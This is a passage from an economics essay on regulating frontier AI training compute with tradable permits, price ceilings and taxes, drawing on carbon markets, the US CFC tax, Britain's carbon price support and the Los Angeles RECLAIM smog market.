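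In *Climate Change Catastrophes*, Pizer (2003) tested a similar objection for carbon. He made climate damage rise more and more abruptly beyond three degrees of warming and compared the best tax with the best cap. The cap did better only once six degrees of warming would cut world output by about half. When he made the damage steep enough to wipe out the economy, both policies were worth about $34 trillion, and the cap's advantage was a little over $600 billion, or roughly 2 percent. That advantage never exceeded 10 percent in any case, so the choice of policy mattered far less than preventing the catastrophe.

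One reason is that a cap on emissions doesn't guarantee a particular temperature. Nobody knows how much warming a ton of carbon dioxide causes, so a cautious government has to set the cap very low, just as it has to set a tax very high. A compute cap has the same weakness, because better algorithms keep changing what a FLOP can do. Pizer also shows that if nobody knows where the threshold is, the expected harm rises gradually, since each further degree adds only some chance of crossing it.

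This is a good argument for a very high tax, but not for the kind of ceiling a government adopts to reassure industry. When damage was gradual, Pizer's best tax started at about $8 a ton and reached $30 by 2060, but to avoid the catastrophe it had to start at $35 and exceed $500. A ceiling low enough to reassure AI developers could easily be too low to prevent a disaster.

Pizer's models also assign probabilities to everything that might go wrong. Hill (2024) argues in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty* that climate uncertainty is too severe for this, and that the usual case for carbon taxes depends on having such probabilities. The objection seems even stronger for AI. A government that doesn't trust any probabilities might choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, which in the table is the limited reserve. However, the table leaves out the sudden disaster, and a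 reserve of five would have allowed that too.

The best argument for a ceiling is political. Pizer doubts that governments would keep to a fairly arbitrary target if it became extremely expensive. If a $5bn permit price led a legislature to abolish the cap, compute would rise to 27 units, so a ceiling that held it at 18 would be much safer.

Some carbon proposals would spend the money from selling extra permits on later emission cuts. A compute regulator could likewise use its $18bn to take six permits off the market the following year, if they still cost $3bn each. The delay does little harm for carbon, but AI developers would already have trained their models, and buying back permits wouldn't remove those models.

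### Three carbon markets

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power plants in the northeastern United States, has a limited reserve of permits. Buyers bought all 5 million in March 2014, when the trigger price was $4, and all 10 million in September 2015, when it was $6. The market had a large surplus of permits from earlier years, and by June 2017 the price had fallen to $2.53. So the buyers were probably stocking up because they expected stricter rules, rather than responding to a shortage.

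Buyers emptied the reserve again in March 2024, when 8.4 million extra permits held the auction price to $16. No permits were left in that year's reserve for the next auction, in June, and the price rose to $21.03. In 2025 the states agreed to create two reserves from 2027, each with 11.75 million permits, at trigger prices of $19.50 and $29.25 that rise by 7 percent a year. The cap for 2027 is about 70 million tons, so using both reserves would raise the supply by about a third.

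California sets a floor and a ceiling on permit prices, which in 2025 were $25.87 and $94.92, and holds two limited reserves of permits for sale at prices in between. All these prices rise by 5 percent a year plus inflation. Through 2025, permits traded much closer to the floor and never reached the ceiling. The floor has often limited sales. In May 2016, for example, buyers wanted only about a tenth of the permits on offer at the floor price, and the state held back the rest. If the price reaches the ceiling, California will sell companies as many permits as they need for their current obligations, but they can't trade or store them. The state must spend the money on emission cuts elsewhere that at least equal the emissions those permits cover.

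Since 2019, the European Union has used its Market Stability Reserve to adjust the number of permits based on how many unused ones companies hold, without setting a price. If they hold more than 1,096 million, the EU withholds 24 percent of that number from auctions over the following year. If they hold fewer than 400 million, it releases 100 million. Companies held about 1,148 million at the end of 2024, so the EU decided to withhold about 276 million.

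This reserve reduces a surplus well, but it isn't a price ceiling. It kept removing permits while the price rose from about €33 at the start of 2021 to €100 in early 2023. A separate EU rule releases 75 million permits if the six-month average price exceeds 2.4 times the average of the previous two years. A compute regulator that adjusted supply based on the number of stored permits would react too late to a sudden algorithmic advance, because it would count them only once a year.

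### Limiting the reserve

With a reserve of three permits, the real cap is 15 units, so the regulator should decide the largest total it can tolerate before it decides the size of the reserve. A regulator that considers 15 units safe may still start at 12 because it wants developers to use the last three only if they are worth a lot. If the algorithms don't improve, compute stays at 12 units, whereas under a plain cap of 15 the permit price would fall to $1bn and developers would use all 15.

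The regulator could also review the evidence before releasing each part of the reserve. If the price rose because of a new commercial product, it would release the permits. If evaluators found that models had become much better at AI research or at designing weapons, it would withhold them. This would make the cost less predictable for developers, who would argue about every decision.

A more promising arrangement would keep the price ceiling for total compute but add a limit on each training run that developers could not pay to exceed. After the rise in value, A could still buy 8 units, but with a run limit of 6 it would have to divide them between at least two models. As in Calero's proposal, the price would address gradual disruption, while the firm limit would address sudden danger. The run limit would have to fall as algorithms improved.

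### Indexing the ceiling

A ceiling fixed in dollars becomes looser as AI becomes more profitable. In the example, once the price is at the ceiling, each $1bn increase in the value of a unit adds 3 units to total compute. If better algorithms raised that value by another $3bn the next year, compute would reach 27 units, more than twice the cap. Cheaper chips have a similar effect. If the cost of compute falls by 30 percent a year, a $1bn unit costs about $0.34bn after three years, which adds another 2 units.

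Price ceilings in carbon markets rise too slowly for AI training compute. At 7 percent a year, a $3bn ceiling takes about ten years to double. Jacoby and Ellerman calculated that even for carbon, a ceiling of $25 a ton rising at that rate would not have brought the United States to its target under the Kyoto climate treaty for many decades, if ever.

The obvious remedy, tying the ceiling to the value of compute, is difficult because nobody publishes that value. Chip rental prices are an imperfect substitute because they reflect the cost of supplying compute, which can fall while developers' willingness to pay for permits rises sharply. Cahill's *The Basis of Intelligence* (2026) reports that exchanges have announced or filed for compute futures, contracts that fix a price for compute in advance. By the end of August, none had final approval or was trading on a US exchange, and the rental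 market was not yet fully standardized.

The regulator could use past permit prices instead. Suppose the ceiling is 1.5 times the average permit price of the previous two years. It starts at $3bn, so the rise in value raises compute to 18 units in the first year. In the second year the ceiling rises to $3.75bn and compute falls to 15.75 units. In the third year the ceiling passes $5bn and compute returns to the cap of 12 units. Developers get two years to adjust, which is reasonable after a commercial boom. After a dangerous breakthrough, however, the limit should be tightest in the first year, and this rule makes it loosest then.

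### Ending the ceiling at a capability trigger

A government could also sell extra permits only until models reach a certain capability, and then return to a strict cap. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends a related approach without a price ceiling, in which the government measures frontier capabilities and uses the results to adjust its rules on how companies allocate compute. It suggests using a single measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests to make it harder to game, and giving outside evaluators access to models that companies use internally.

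The trigger would give developers a strong reason to hide what their models can do. In the example, ending the ceiling after the rise in value raises the permit price from $3bn to $5bn. If A buys all its permits, the increase costs it $14bn a year, and B and C lose $10bn and $6bn. All three lose even if only one of them has built the dangerous model, so none has a financial reason to report it. Evaluators with their own access to the models would therefore be essential.

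The trigger must also come well before the danger, because a test reveals an ability only after a developer has used the compute to create it. *How to pace the US frontier* offers another option that depends less on testing. Companies would have to wait, perhaps nine months, after training a model before using it for AI research. Whatever the price of permits, officials would then have time to study a new model before it could speed up work on its successor.

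### Buying permits to store

Many carbon markets let companies save permits for later years. Jacoby and Ellerman think this can eventually replace a safety valve. Companies save permits when they are cheap and use them when they are expensive, which raises low prices as well as lowering high ones. Saving permits doesn't help at the start of a scheme, when nobody has any saved.

Storing permits is riskier for compute, because a company could use several years' permits in one year. Suppose the cap is 12 units in each of two years, everyone knows that the rise in value will come in the second year, and developers discount the future at 10 percent. Without a price ceiling, they use 8 units in the first year and 16 in the second. The total is still 24, but compute use exceeds the cap by a third in the same year that algorithms improve.

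Suppose the regulator has a $3bn ceiling this year and plans to abolish it next year. The developers buy about two extra permits before the ceiling ends. They use 9 units this year and 17 next year. By then the regulator has stopped selling extra permits and thinks the cap is 12. The developers would buy many more extra permits if they expected a larger rise in value.

California's rule against saving permits bought at the ceiling reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a developer could use those permits now and save its ordinary ones. To prevent this, a compute scheme would need to make all permits expire at the end of the year or limit how many saved permits developers can use at once. Either rule would make prices less stable, so a limited reserve would be more useful.

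### Lobbying over the price

A ceiling gives the industry a single number to lobby over. After the rise in value, lowering it from $3bn to $2bn would be worth $8.5bn a year to A if A bought all its permits, $6.5bn to B and $4.5bn to C. Companies that had stored permits would want the ceiling raised, since their permits would gain value. Pizer is right that once the rules are set, a fixed ceiling removes the reason to exaggerate costs, but it makes exaggeration more profitable while legislators are choosing or reviewing the ceiling.

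The climate debate shows how a low price ceiling can anger both sides. According to Jacoby and Ellerman, some opponents of strict targets feared that the government would introduce a low ceiling and then raise it quickly. Environmental groups suspected that the ceiling's real purpose was to weaken the target. Jacoby and Ellerman expected constant conflict if the ceiling stayed low for years and emissions never came near the cap. They thought politicians would be more likely to drop the gradually rising price than the target.

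Countries that trade permits with each other would also have to agree on a ceiling. If one country sold unlimited permits at $3bn and its neighbor had a strict cap, companies could buy permits in the first and use them in the second. The lowest ceiling would then set the price everywhere. Jacoby and Ellerman doubted that a common ceiling would be any easier to negotiate than a global carbon tax.

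## A tax and tradable permits on the same good

A tax on top of the permits either leaves compute at the cap or pushes it lower, because developers still need a permit for every unit. A price ceiling, by contrast, lets compute exceed the cap when permits become expensive.

In the three-developer example with 12 tradable permits, a unit costs $1bn and its permit costs $2bn. At this full price of $3bn, the developers want exactly 12 units. Suppose the government adds a tax of $1bn per unit. If permits still cost $2bn, the developers would want only 9 units and three permits would go unsold. So the permit price falls to $1bn, the full price stays at $3bn, and A, B and C still use 6, 4 and 2 units. The government collects $12bn, and the total value of the permits falls by the same amount.

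A tax of $3bn raises the full price to $4bn even if permits cost nothing. The developers then use 5, 3 and 1 units, and the three unused permits make all the others worthless. Only the stricter of the two policies determines how much compute developers use:

Total compute = the smaller of the cap and the amount developers would buy under the tax alone

Permit price = the price without the tax, minus the tax (or zero, if the tax is larger)

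Either policy can become the stricter one. The table shows total compute and the permit price before and after the value of every unit changes by $3bn.

| Tax a unit | At the start | After a rise in value | After a fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12 units, $2bn | 12 units, $5bn | 9 units, $0 |
| $1bn | 12 units, $1bn | 12 units, $4bn | 6 units, $0 |
| $3bn | 9 units, $0 | 12 units, $2bn | 2 units, $0 |

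The tax works like a price floor. It limits compute when demand is weak or the cap is generous, while the cap limits compute when demand is strong. If AI keeps becoming more valuable, a fixed cap will probably be stricter than the tax most of the time. Under a cap that doubles every year, as in Plan A, the tax could matter more. In the second year of that example, developers wanted 18 units under a cap of 24, so permits were worthless. An annual tax of $1bn a unit would have cut compute to 15 units and raised $15bn.

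### Who pays the tax

Suppose each developer received four permits free. Without the tax, C sells two of them to A for $4bn. With a tax of $1bn per unit, C gets only $2bn for them and pays $2bn in tax on the two units it uses, so it is $4bn worse off. A pays $6bn in tax but saves $2bn on the permits it buys, so it also loses $4bn. B neither buys nor sells permits, and pays $4bn in tax. Each developer loses $1bn for every permit it received free, however much compute it uses.

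If the government auctions the permits instead, a tax announced beforehand raises no extra money. Developers bid $1bn less for each permit, so the government collects $12bn from the auction and $12bn from the tax instead of $24bn from the auction alone. A tax announced after the auction raises more, but at the expense of developers who paid $2bn each for permits now worth $1bn.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals in the United States

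The United States combined tradable permits with a tax to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Companies used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and solvents. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required industrial countries to freeze CFC production at 1986 levels and then reduce it. In August 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued rules to halve production and imports through tradable allowances, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*. EPA gave the allowances free to existing producers and importers, based on how much each had produced or imported in 1986.

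In *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, Palmer and Quinn (1981) predicted that capping production at its 1980 level would transfer wealth away from the industries that used CFCs and from their customers. EPA also feared that windfall profits would give producers a reason to delay substitutes, because a cheap substitute would lower the price of CFCs and the value of the allowances.

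EPA nevertheless rejected an auction. Hembra (1989) explained the reasons to Congress on behalf of its audit agency in *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals and Legal Issues*. Free allowances were clearly lawful, and they were easy to administer because there were so few producers. A court might have ruled that an auction or a fee was a tax, which an agency can't impose without clear authority from Congress. In 1974, for example, the Supreme Court had overturned a ruling in favor of a federal charge of 30 cents per cable television subscriber. If an auction replaced the free allowances and a court then struck it down, the country might break the treaty. Hembra therefore thought Congress should legislate. A compute regulator that wanted to auction permits under a general safety law could face the same challenge.

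Congress enacted an excise tax that took effect in January 1990. One of its purposes was to capture some of the windfall, according to Hammitt (2009), in *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*. The tax per pound of a chemical was a base rate multiplied by a factor for how much the chemical damaged the ozone layer.

| Year | Base rate a pound | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
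| 1990 | $1.37 | $360m |
| 1992 | $1.67 | $580m |
| 1993 | $3.35 | $757m |
| 1994 | $4.35 | $612m |
| 1995 | $5.35 | $515m |

The 1990 revenue figure is from ILSR, an American research group. The rest of the table comes from *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993* and *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*, two articles by Sara Boroshok, an economist at the Internal Revenue Service. Companies reported selling or using 375 million pounds of these chemicals in 1993 and 135 million in 1995, a drop of 64 percent. Revenue fell by only about a third because the tax rate kept rising.

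### Did the tax or the cap reduce production?

Boroshok describes two views of the tax. In one, it raised prices enough to cut use below what the treaty allowed. In the other, it was a windfall tax, since the limits on production would have raised prices anyway and the producers would have kept the extra revenue. Boroshok's later article leans toward the second view, while Hoerner takes the first and credits the tax with cuts well beyond what the treaty required.

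That comparison with the treaty isn't enough to show that the tax caused the reduction, because American limits were also stricter than the treaty's. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 set a tighter interim timetable, and in 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced a faster phase-out. Production could therefore have been well below the treaty's limit and still at the American one. Companies also knew that a ban was coming in 1996, which gave them a reason to switch early. Allowance prices would be better evidence, because if allowances had become worthless, the cap was no longer limiting production.

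The tax's effect may also have differed between chemicals. Under the full formula, the 1993 tax on halon-1301, a fire-extinguishing gas with ten times the ozone-depleting power of the main CFCs, would have been $33.50 a pound. Congress phased in the tax on halons, so the actual rate was about 25 cents. The tax therefore probably contributed little to any fall in halon production up to then. It could have mattered much more for CFC-12, the refrigerant that brought in about two-thirds of the revenue.

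### Stockpiles and smuggling

A tax that rises every year gives companies a reason to stock up before each increase. Congress addressed this by making wholesalers and other holders of existing stocks pay the difference between the old and new rates each January. A holder who had bought CFC-12 in 1992, when the tax was $1.67 a pound, owed another $1.68 a pound at the start of 1993.

This tax removed the gain from buying before a tax rise, but not the gain from buying before the ban. The stocks subject to it grew by 35 percent during 1993, to 58 million pounds, and reached 62 million a year later. Boroshok reports an estimate that companies had stockpiled 90 to 150 million pounds of CFCs for servicing air conditioners, at retail prices of $28 to $40 a pound. The base tax in 1996 was $5.80 a pound, so the stockpiles' owners probably received much of the value created by the shortage.

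Smugglers also profited from the shortage. Developing countries had ten more years to phase out CFCs, so cheap supplies were still available abroad. *How to Enforce a Carbon Tax* (Pasfield and Paeffgen, 2013) reports that in the mid-1990s CFCs were second only to cocaine among goods smuggled through the port of Miami. Boroshok cites an estimate of 20 million pounds smuggled and about $100 million a year in lost tax.

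Pasfield and Paeffgen argue that the tax made smuggling more profitable, but this is true only if the tax raised the American price. While the cap restricted sales more than the tax did, the price depended on the shortage, and the tax mostly determined how lawful sellers and the government divided the proceeds. Smugglers paid no tax and needed no allowance, so they kept the whole difference between the American price and the cost abroad. Lowering the tax during that time would have left smuggling about as profitable.

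Enforcement was weak at first because EPA and the Customs Service each had half of the information. EPA knew which companies held allowances and checked them carefully, but was largely unaware of importers that had none. The Customs Service knew who was importing CFCs but didn't know about the phase-out. A compute regulator could have the same problem if it audited registered developers while customs officers, who saw the chip shipments, had no list of permit holders.

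Recycled chemicals created another loophole. They were legal to trade, and those recycled in the United States were exempt from the tax, which made new chemicals harder to track. A permit system that exempts older chips would similarly encourage sellers to pass off new chips as old ones.

### Britain's carbon tax under the EU cap

Britain's carbon price support was a different combination, a national tax under an international cap. From April 2013, British power plants paid this tax on fossil fuels as well as buying permits in the EU carbon market. The government wanted a carbon price that would rise predictably, and the tax was supposed to make up the difference when EU permits were too cheap. The tax started at about £5 per tonne of carbon dioxide and reached £18 in 2015, about three times the price of an EU permit. The government then froze the rate because the gap between carbon prices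 in Britain and the rest of Europe had become so large.

Coal's share of British electricity fell from about 40 percent in 2012 to 5 percent in 2018. *Carbon Pricing and Power Sector Decarbonization* (Leroutier, 2022) compared Britain with a weighted combination of other European countries. It found that Britain's power-sector emissions were 20 to 26 percent lower on average in 2013–2017, and attributed most of that difference to the tax. *How Effective Is Carbon Pricing?* (Abrell, Kosch and Rausch, 2022) used machine learning to predict what British plants would have done without the tax, and estimated that the tax cut emissions by only 6.2 percent in 2013–2016. The tax's effect is hard to isolate because EU air pollution rules were also closing coal plants.

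Both studies find that the tax reduced emissions in Britain, even though the EU already had a cap. This is consistent with the rule about the stricter policy, because British plants were a small part of a large market. Their lower demand hardly changed the permit price, so the tax added almost its full amount to their costs. But everyone else could still use the permits that British plants no longer needed. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing emissions down in one place makes them rise in another.

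Companies probably did not use most of those permits immediately, because they already had a large surplus. The Market Stability Reserve later withheld part of that surplus, and in 2023 the EU started canceling most of the permits in the reserve. At a rate of 24 percent a year, the reserve would take in about three-quarters of any additional surplus within five years. So part of the British reduction probably became permanent, but only because the EU had changed its cap. In 2021 Britain replaced the EU market with its own. Since then, lower emissions from British power plants have left more permits for British factories and airlines.

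### A compute tax on top of permits

A tax on all AI chips would similarly have little effect on training already under a binding cap. If the tax added $1bn to the cost of each unit, developers would still use 12 units for training and pay $1bn less for each training permit. But inference needs no permit in this case, so its cost would rise by the full $1bn per unit. A government that introduced the tax to slow training would mainly reduce the use of finished models.

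A tax can still slow training when the permits don't limit compute. The permits may fail to do so under Bornstein and Bedi's formula, because permits that developers earn by using compute hardly discourage them from using more. The same applies to caps that companies can't trade. Under Calero's design, B was below its own cap, so a tax made it give up a unit.

For chips, the strongest reason to combine a tax with permits is that older chips may not need permits. Like the American tax on CFC stocks, a chip tax would also apply to companies that had bought before the limit began. In the first year of the Plan A example, an annual tax of $2bn per unit on all 12 units would reduce the permit price to zero and raise $24bn, twice as much as the permit auction, without changing the number of chips.

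A fixed tax would capture a smaller share of the windfall as permits became more valuable. After the rise in value, 12 free permits are worth $60bn, and a tax of $1bn a unit takes back a fifth of that. Congress raised the CFC tax several times as the limits tightened, but an auction would have followed the market price without new legislation. If a compute regulator has clear authority to hold an auction, that is probably a simpler way than a tax to recover the windfall from new permits.

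A national tax on training has a further problem if the cap is international. Suppose A and B are in one country, C is in another, and they share the cap of 12. A and B's country taxes training within its borders at $1bn a unit. The permit price falls to about $1.3bn, A and B use 5.7 and 3.7 units, and C expands from 2 to 2.7. The total is still 12. If A and B can train in C's country without extra cost, they will move their runs there, go back to 6 and 4 units, and pay no tax.

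To reduce the world total, the first country would have to withdraw some of its own permits from the market or persuade the others to lower the cap. The EU now addresses the same problem by allowing governments to cancel permits when their national policies close power plants.

The first country could also tax models that companies train abroad and sell to its residents. The American CFC tax covered imported products even if the chemicals were no longer in them. An importer of computers whose circuit boards had been cleaned with CFCs paid an amount set by a standard table, unless it could show that the maker had used less. The tax on these imports raised $70m in 1995, about 14 percent of the CFC tax's revenue. Under a similar rule for AI, the government could estimate the training compute of each foreign model and let the developer prove a lower figure. Companies could then no longer avoid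 the tax on a model sold at home by training it abroad, although total training would still equal the international cap.

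## Permit markets with few buyers

A tax works much the same however many companies pay it, but a permit market needs enough traders that none of them can control the price. The examples so far have assumed that A, B and C take the permit price as given, which may not hold with so few frontier developers.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (September 2026) lists the largest frontier developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* refers to six leading firms in China. Together that makes eleven firms, though some of the Chinese ones may train well below the frontier. Carbon markets, by comparison, usually cover hundreds or thousands of plants.

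A permit market would have more buyers if the cap covered all AI chips rather than only training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory roughly another 15 percent. On these figures, other users accounted for more than half of the compute, and they would compete with these companies for permits.

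### Holding back to move the price

Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, analyzed a permit market in which only one firm is large enough to affect the price. Whether that firm buys or sells permits depends on how many the government gave it. If it buys, it buys fewer than it would in a competitive market, to keep the price down, and if it sells, it sells fewer, to keep the price up.

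Suppose that A knows it can move the price, while B and C take the price as given. If A uses q units under the cap of 12, B and C must make do with the rest, and the permit price is q/2 − 1, in billions of dollars. If A received a permits free, it stops buying or selling when

8 − q = (q/2 − 1) + (q − a)/2

The left side is what one more permit is worth to A. The right side is the price of that permit plus how much buying it adds to the cost of the other permits A buys. The solution is q = 4.5 + a/4.

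| Permits A received free | A | B | C | Permit price | Cost of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 2.75 | $1.25bn | $7.7bn |
| 4 | 5.5 | 4.25 | 2.25 | $1.75bn | $6.2bn |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | $2bn | $6bn |
| 12 | 7.5 | 3.25 | 1.25 | $2.75bn | $7.7bn |

If A receives the 6 permits it would use in a competitive market, it has no reason to manipulate the price. With equal shares of 4 permits, its manipulation wastes only about $0.2bn. Even the worst cases in the table cost less than equal shares without trade, which cost $10bn. Total compute stays at 12 units in every case.

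Auctions don't solve the problem. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, shows that a large firm can gain by staying out of an auction in which everyone pays the same price. In a competitive auction, A would buy 6 permits for $12bn. If B and C instead bought all 12 permits, A could buy 4.5 from them for about $5.6bn. A would be $2.25bn better off, after subtracting the value of the compute it gave up.

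Montero's remedy is to refund part of each firm's payment, so that it pays only what its permits would have been worth to the other bidders. A firm then gains nothing by bidding less than the permits are worth to it. In the example, A would pay $4bn for 6 permits, B $4bn for 4 and C $3bn for 2. The permits go to the developers that value them most, but the government collects $11bn instead of $24bn, and the largest developer pays the least per permit. Legislators would find that hard to defend, especially if they had promised to share the revenue with the public. If all three developers colluded, they could also get every permit for nothing.

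Theory gives much weaker guidance when there are several large firms. Montero finds that one common model predicts almost no trade when there are few small firms, even between two large ones that would both gain from it. In another, buyers understate what they would pay and sellers overstate the price they need, but the distortion shrinks as the number of firms grows. A more flexible version would probably have many possible outcomes, including the competitive one. So nobody can calculate in advance how badly a market of eleven developers would work. Experience on the Fox River in Wisconsin is discouraging. Paper mills and wastewater plants there could trade pollution rights in the early 1980s, and trading apparently offered large savings, but Montero reports only one documented trade.

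### Buying permits to shut out a rival

A developer may also buy permits because its competitors need them. Misiolek and Elder (1989), in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights*, pointed out that a dominant firm can raise its rivals' costs this way and recover the expense in its product market.

Suppose the three developers have traded to 6, 4 and 2 units. After paying for compute, C would gain $6bn from using its two permits. A would gain only $2bn from them, because its seventh and eighth units are less valuable than C's first two. A will still buy them if shutting C out is worth more than $4bn to A. The developers then use 8, 4 and 0 units, and the cost of restraint rises from $6bn to $10bn. That is the same cost as with equal shares and no trade, so trade has not made the cap any less costly, and it has left fewer companies at the frontier.

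However, C could take A's $6bn and then re-enter the market by buying a permit from B. B would sell one for about $3bn, because a permit is worth more to C than B's last one is to B. To keep C out, A would need either a promise from C not to return, which competition authorities might well prohibit, or to hold the price at $4bn. At that price B would also sell, and A would end up with ten permits but use only eight. Even if A paid sellers only what the permits were worth to them, it would spend $12bn to gain $2bn of useful compute.

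Exclusion is therefore expensive in an open market. It makes little sense for A to spend $10bn to win ordinary customers from C, because C's annual revenue was $5bn in the earlier fee example and B would win some of those customers without paying anything. But if the developers expect that whichever company first builds a much more powerful system will earn far more than the others, A might consider $10bn a reasonable price.

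Cloud companies may have cheaper ways to limit a competitor's compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their compute from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. If the owner of the chips has to hold the permits, Google could decide how much compute goes to Anthropic, which competes with Google's own laboratory. Giving the permits to the developer that runs the training would avoid this, though the developer would still need to rent chips from someone.

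Carlén (2002) notes in *Exclusionary Manipulation of Carbon Permit Markets* that giving each firm the right number of permits can't by itself remove the incentive to exclude rivals. Exclusion is also hard to detect, since a company that buys many permits may simply want to use them for training. In Montero's numerical example, market power raises both permit and product prices without changing the number of permits traded.

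### Exclusion in the laboratory

*Strategic Manipulation of Pollution Permit Markets* (Brown-Kruse, Elliott and Godby, 1995) and *Market Power in Laboratory Emission Permit Markets* (Godby, 2002) tested these theories with people who played competing firms. In the sessions relevant here, one dominant firm started with all ten permits and the small firms with none. Carlén repeated the experiment with economics students in Stockholm, using the same costs but different trading rules. The table gives averages over the last five trading periods of each experiment. Efficiency is the players' gains as a share of the greatest possible gains, and prices are in thousands of Swedish kronor.

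| Result | Permits kept by the dominant firm | Closing permit price | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for a competitive market | 6–7 | 105–110 | 100% |
| Prediction for exclusion | 9 | 180 | 93% |
| Brown-Kruse and colleagues | 7.8 | 202 | 90% |
| Godby | 6.2 | 156 | 90% |
| Carlén | 6.2 | 116 | 92% |

If the firms had not traded permits, efficiency would have been 93 or 94 percent, so trade slightly lowered efficiency in the first two experiments. Carlén's players had only five periods that counted, and they improved with practice. In the last two periods the permit price averaged 100 and efficiency was 96 percent. Carlén concludes that his results reject the theory of exclusion, although the dominant firm did hold back some of its electricity. Each of the three experiments had only three sessions of this kind, so none of the averages is very reliable.

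Carlén changed several rules at once and couldn't tell which change mattered. One change let firms sell electricity first and buy permits after they knew what the electricity had earned. Firms in the earlier experiments had to obtain permits before they could produce anything. A regulator can't safely let developers buy permits after frontier training, because a developer that failed to find them would already have the model. A compute market would therefore probably resemble the earlier experiments, in which exclusion was more of a problem.

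### The Los Angeles smog market

Southern California's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, or RECLAIM, shows that a market can become thin even with hundreds of participants. It opened in 1994 with 390, each of which needed a permit for every pound of nitrogen oxides it emitted. Until 1999 there were more permits than emissions. The limit kept tightening, and in 2000 California's power plants had to generate much more electricity because less came from other states.

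*Using Environmental Emissions Permit Prices to Raise Electricity Prices* (Kolstad and Wolak, 2003) reports that permits for the year 2000 sold for an average of $2.25 a pound in 1999 and $21.11 in 2000. Trades became more frequent but much smaller, with the average trade falling from 134,000 permits in 1998 to 11,900 by 2001.

Kolstad and Wolak examined 1,792 permit trades. Electricity companies with some plants inside the Los Angeles district and others outside it paid 21 to 27 percent more than other buyers for permits for the year 2000, and 25 to 30 percent more for 2001 permits. They had paid no more than other buyers for earlier years' permits.

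Kolstad and Wolak suggest that these companies wanted permits to look expensive. The most expensive plant in use set the electricity price for a whole region. With permits at $21 a pound, a dirty plant that emitted 5 pounds per megawatt-hour could claim $105 in permit costs for each megawatt-hour. Its owner could use this to justify a high bid and earn the higher price on all its other plants, including those that needed no permits. Montero offers another explanation, that power companies in a hurry to produce were in a weak bargaining position. He also points out that the strategy Kolstad and Wolak describe differs from exclusion and depended on features peculiar to California.

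Permits to build AI chips could create a similar incentive. If the annual permit price rose by $1bn, a cloud company with four units of older chips that need no permits would earn another $4bn a year in rent, so it might overpay for a few new permits to push up the price.

Emissions under RECLAIM also exceeded the cap when permits became scarce. *RECLAIM*, a review by South Coast AQMD, the agency that runs the market, says emissions stayed within the cap every year except 2000 and 2001. By mid-2001 the market had effectively stopped applying to power plants.

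Large traders don't always distort permit markets. In the American sulfur market, four companies received 43 percent of the permits for 1995–1999. Montero reports that the industry's emissions still followed roughly the path that a competitive model predicts. The four companies bought heavily from 2000, which sellers trying to keep permits scarce would not do. Some of them also made large sales, which would have defeated any attempt to push prices down as buyers. But nobody had compared permit prices with the companies' costs, which would be a better test.

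### Holding limits and reserved permits

A holding limit restricts how many permits one company may own. In the example, a limit of 6 would stop A from shutting C out and would cost nothing at first, since A wants only 6. But if a discovery later raised the value of every unit by $3bn for A alone, the most valuable split of the 12 permits would be 8 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. The limit would keep the split at 6, 4 and 2 and waste $3bn. A government worried about very large training runs might accept that cost. The limit has to cover affiliated companies and anyone who holds permits on a developer's behalf.

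Governments have long used such limits when auctioning radio spectrum to mobile phone companies. In Britain's auction of 2000, no company could win more than one of the five licenses, and the largest was reserved for a newcomer. Nine newcomers bid against the four existing operators, and the auction raised £22.5bn. The reserved license sold for £4.4bn, while Vodafone paid £6.0bn for a smaller one, so the government probably lost money by reserving that license. But the newcomers made the existing operators pay more for the other licenses.

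Until 2003, the United States limited how much spectrum a carrier could hold in one area. Within three years of the limit ending, mergers had reduced the six national carriers to four. The mergers might have happened anyway, but the limit would have made them harder.

Reserving permits for small companies can also go wrong. In 1996 the American government held a spectrum auction for smaller firms and let them pay in installments. NextWave bid $4.7bn, went bankrupt in 1998, and fought the government in court for years while much of the spectrum lay unused. A compute regulator should therefore ask for payment in advance, even from startups.

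Reserving a small share of the permits for universities would cost the three developers little. Reserving one of the 12 units would cost them about $2.2bn, but a tenth of a unit, enough for ten training runs of 10^25 FLOP, would cost them $0.2bn. Universities would still have to pay for the compute, about $10m a run, and the regulator would have to ban universities from reselling the permits or training models for the large developers.

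### Expiring permits and frequent auctions

If permits expire at the end of each year, a company can't stockpile them to keep them from rivals later. Expiry also prevents the sudden surge in compute that saved permits can cause. A could still buy permits and leave them idle during the year. The regulator could take back unused permits in time for others to use them, but A might then run pointless computations to keep them, at a cost of $1bn a unit.

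Expiry has another drawback, because letting companies store permits weakens a large buyer. If A tries to hold down this year's price, other companies can keep their permits and sell them when the price rises. In a simulation that Montero describes, a single large buyer facing sellers who could store permits lowered the initial price by only about 4 percent and raised total costs by 7 percent. A single large seller raised the price by 55 percent and costs by 28 percent. The case for expiry is therefore strongest when the main danger is a large seller or a hoarder. If the government auctions all the permits and the main danger is a large buyer, expiry may make the problem worse.

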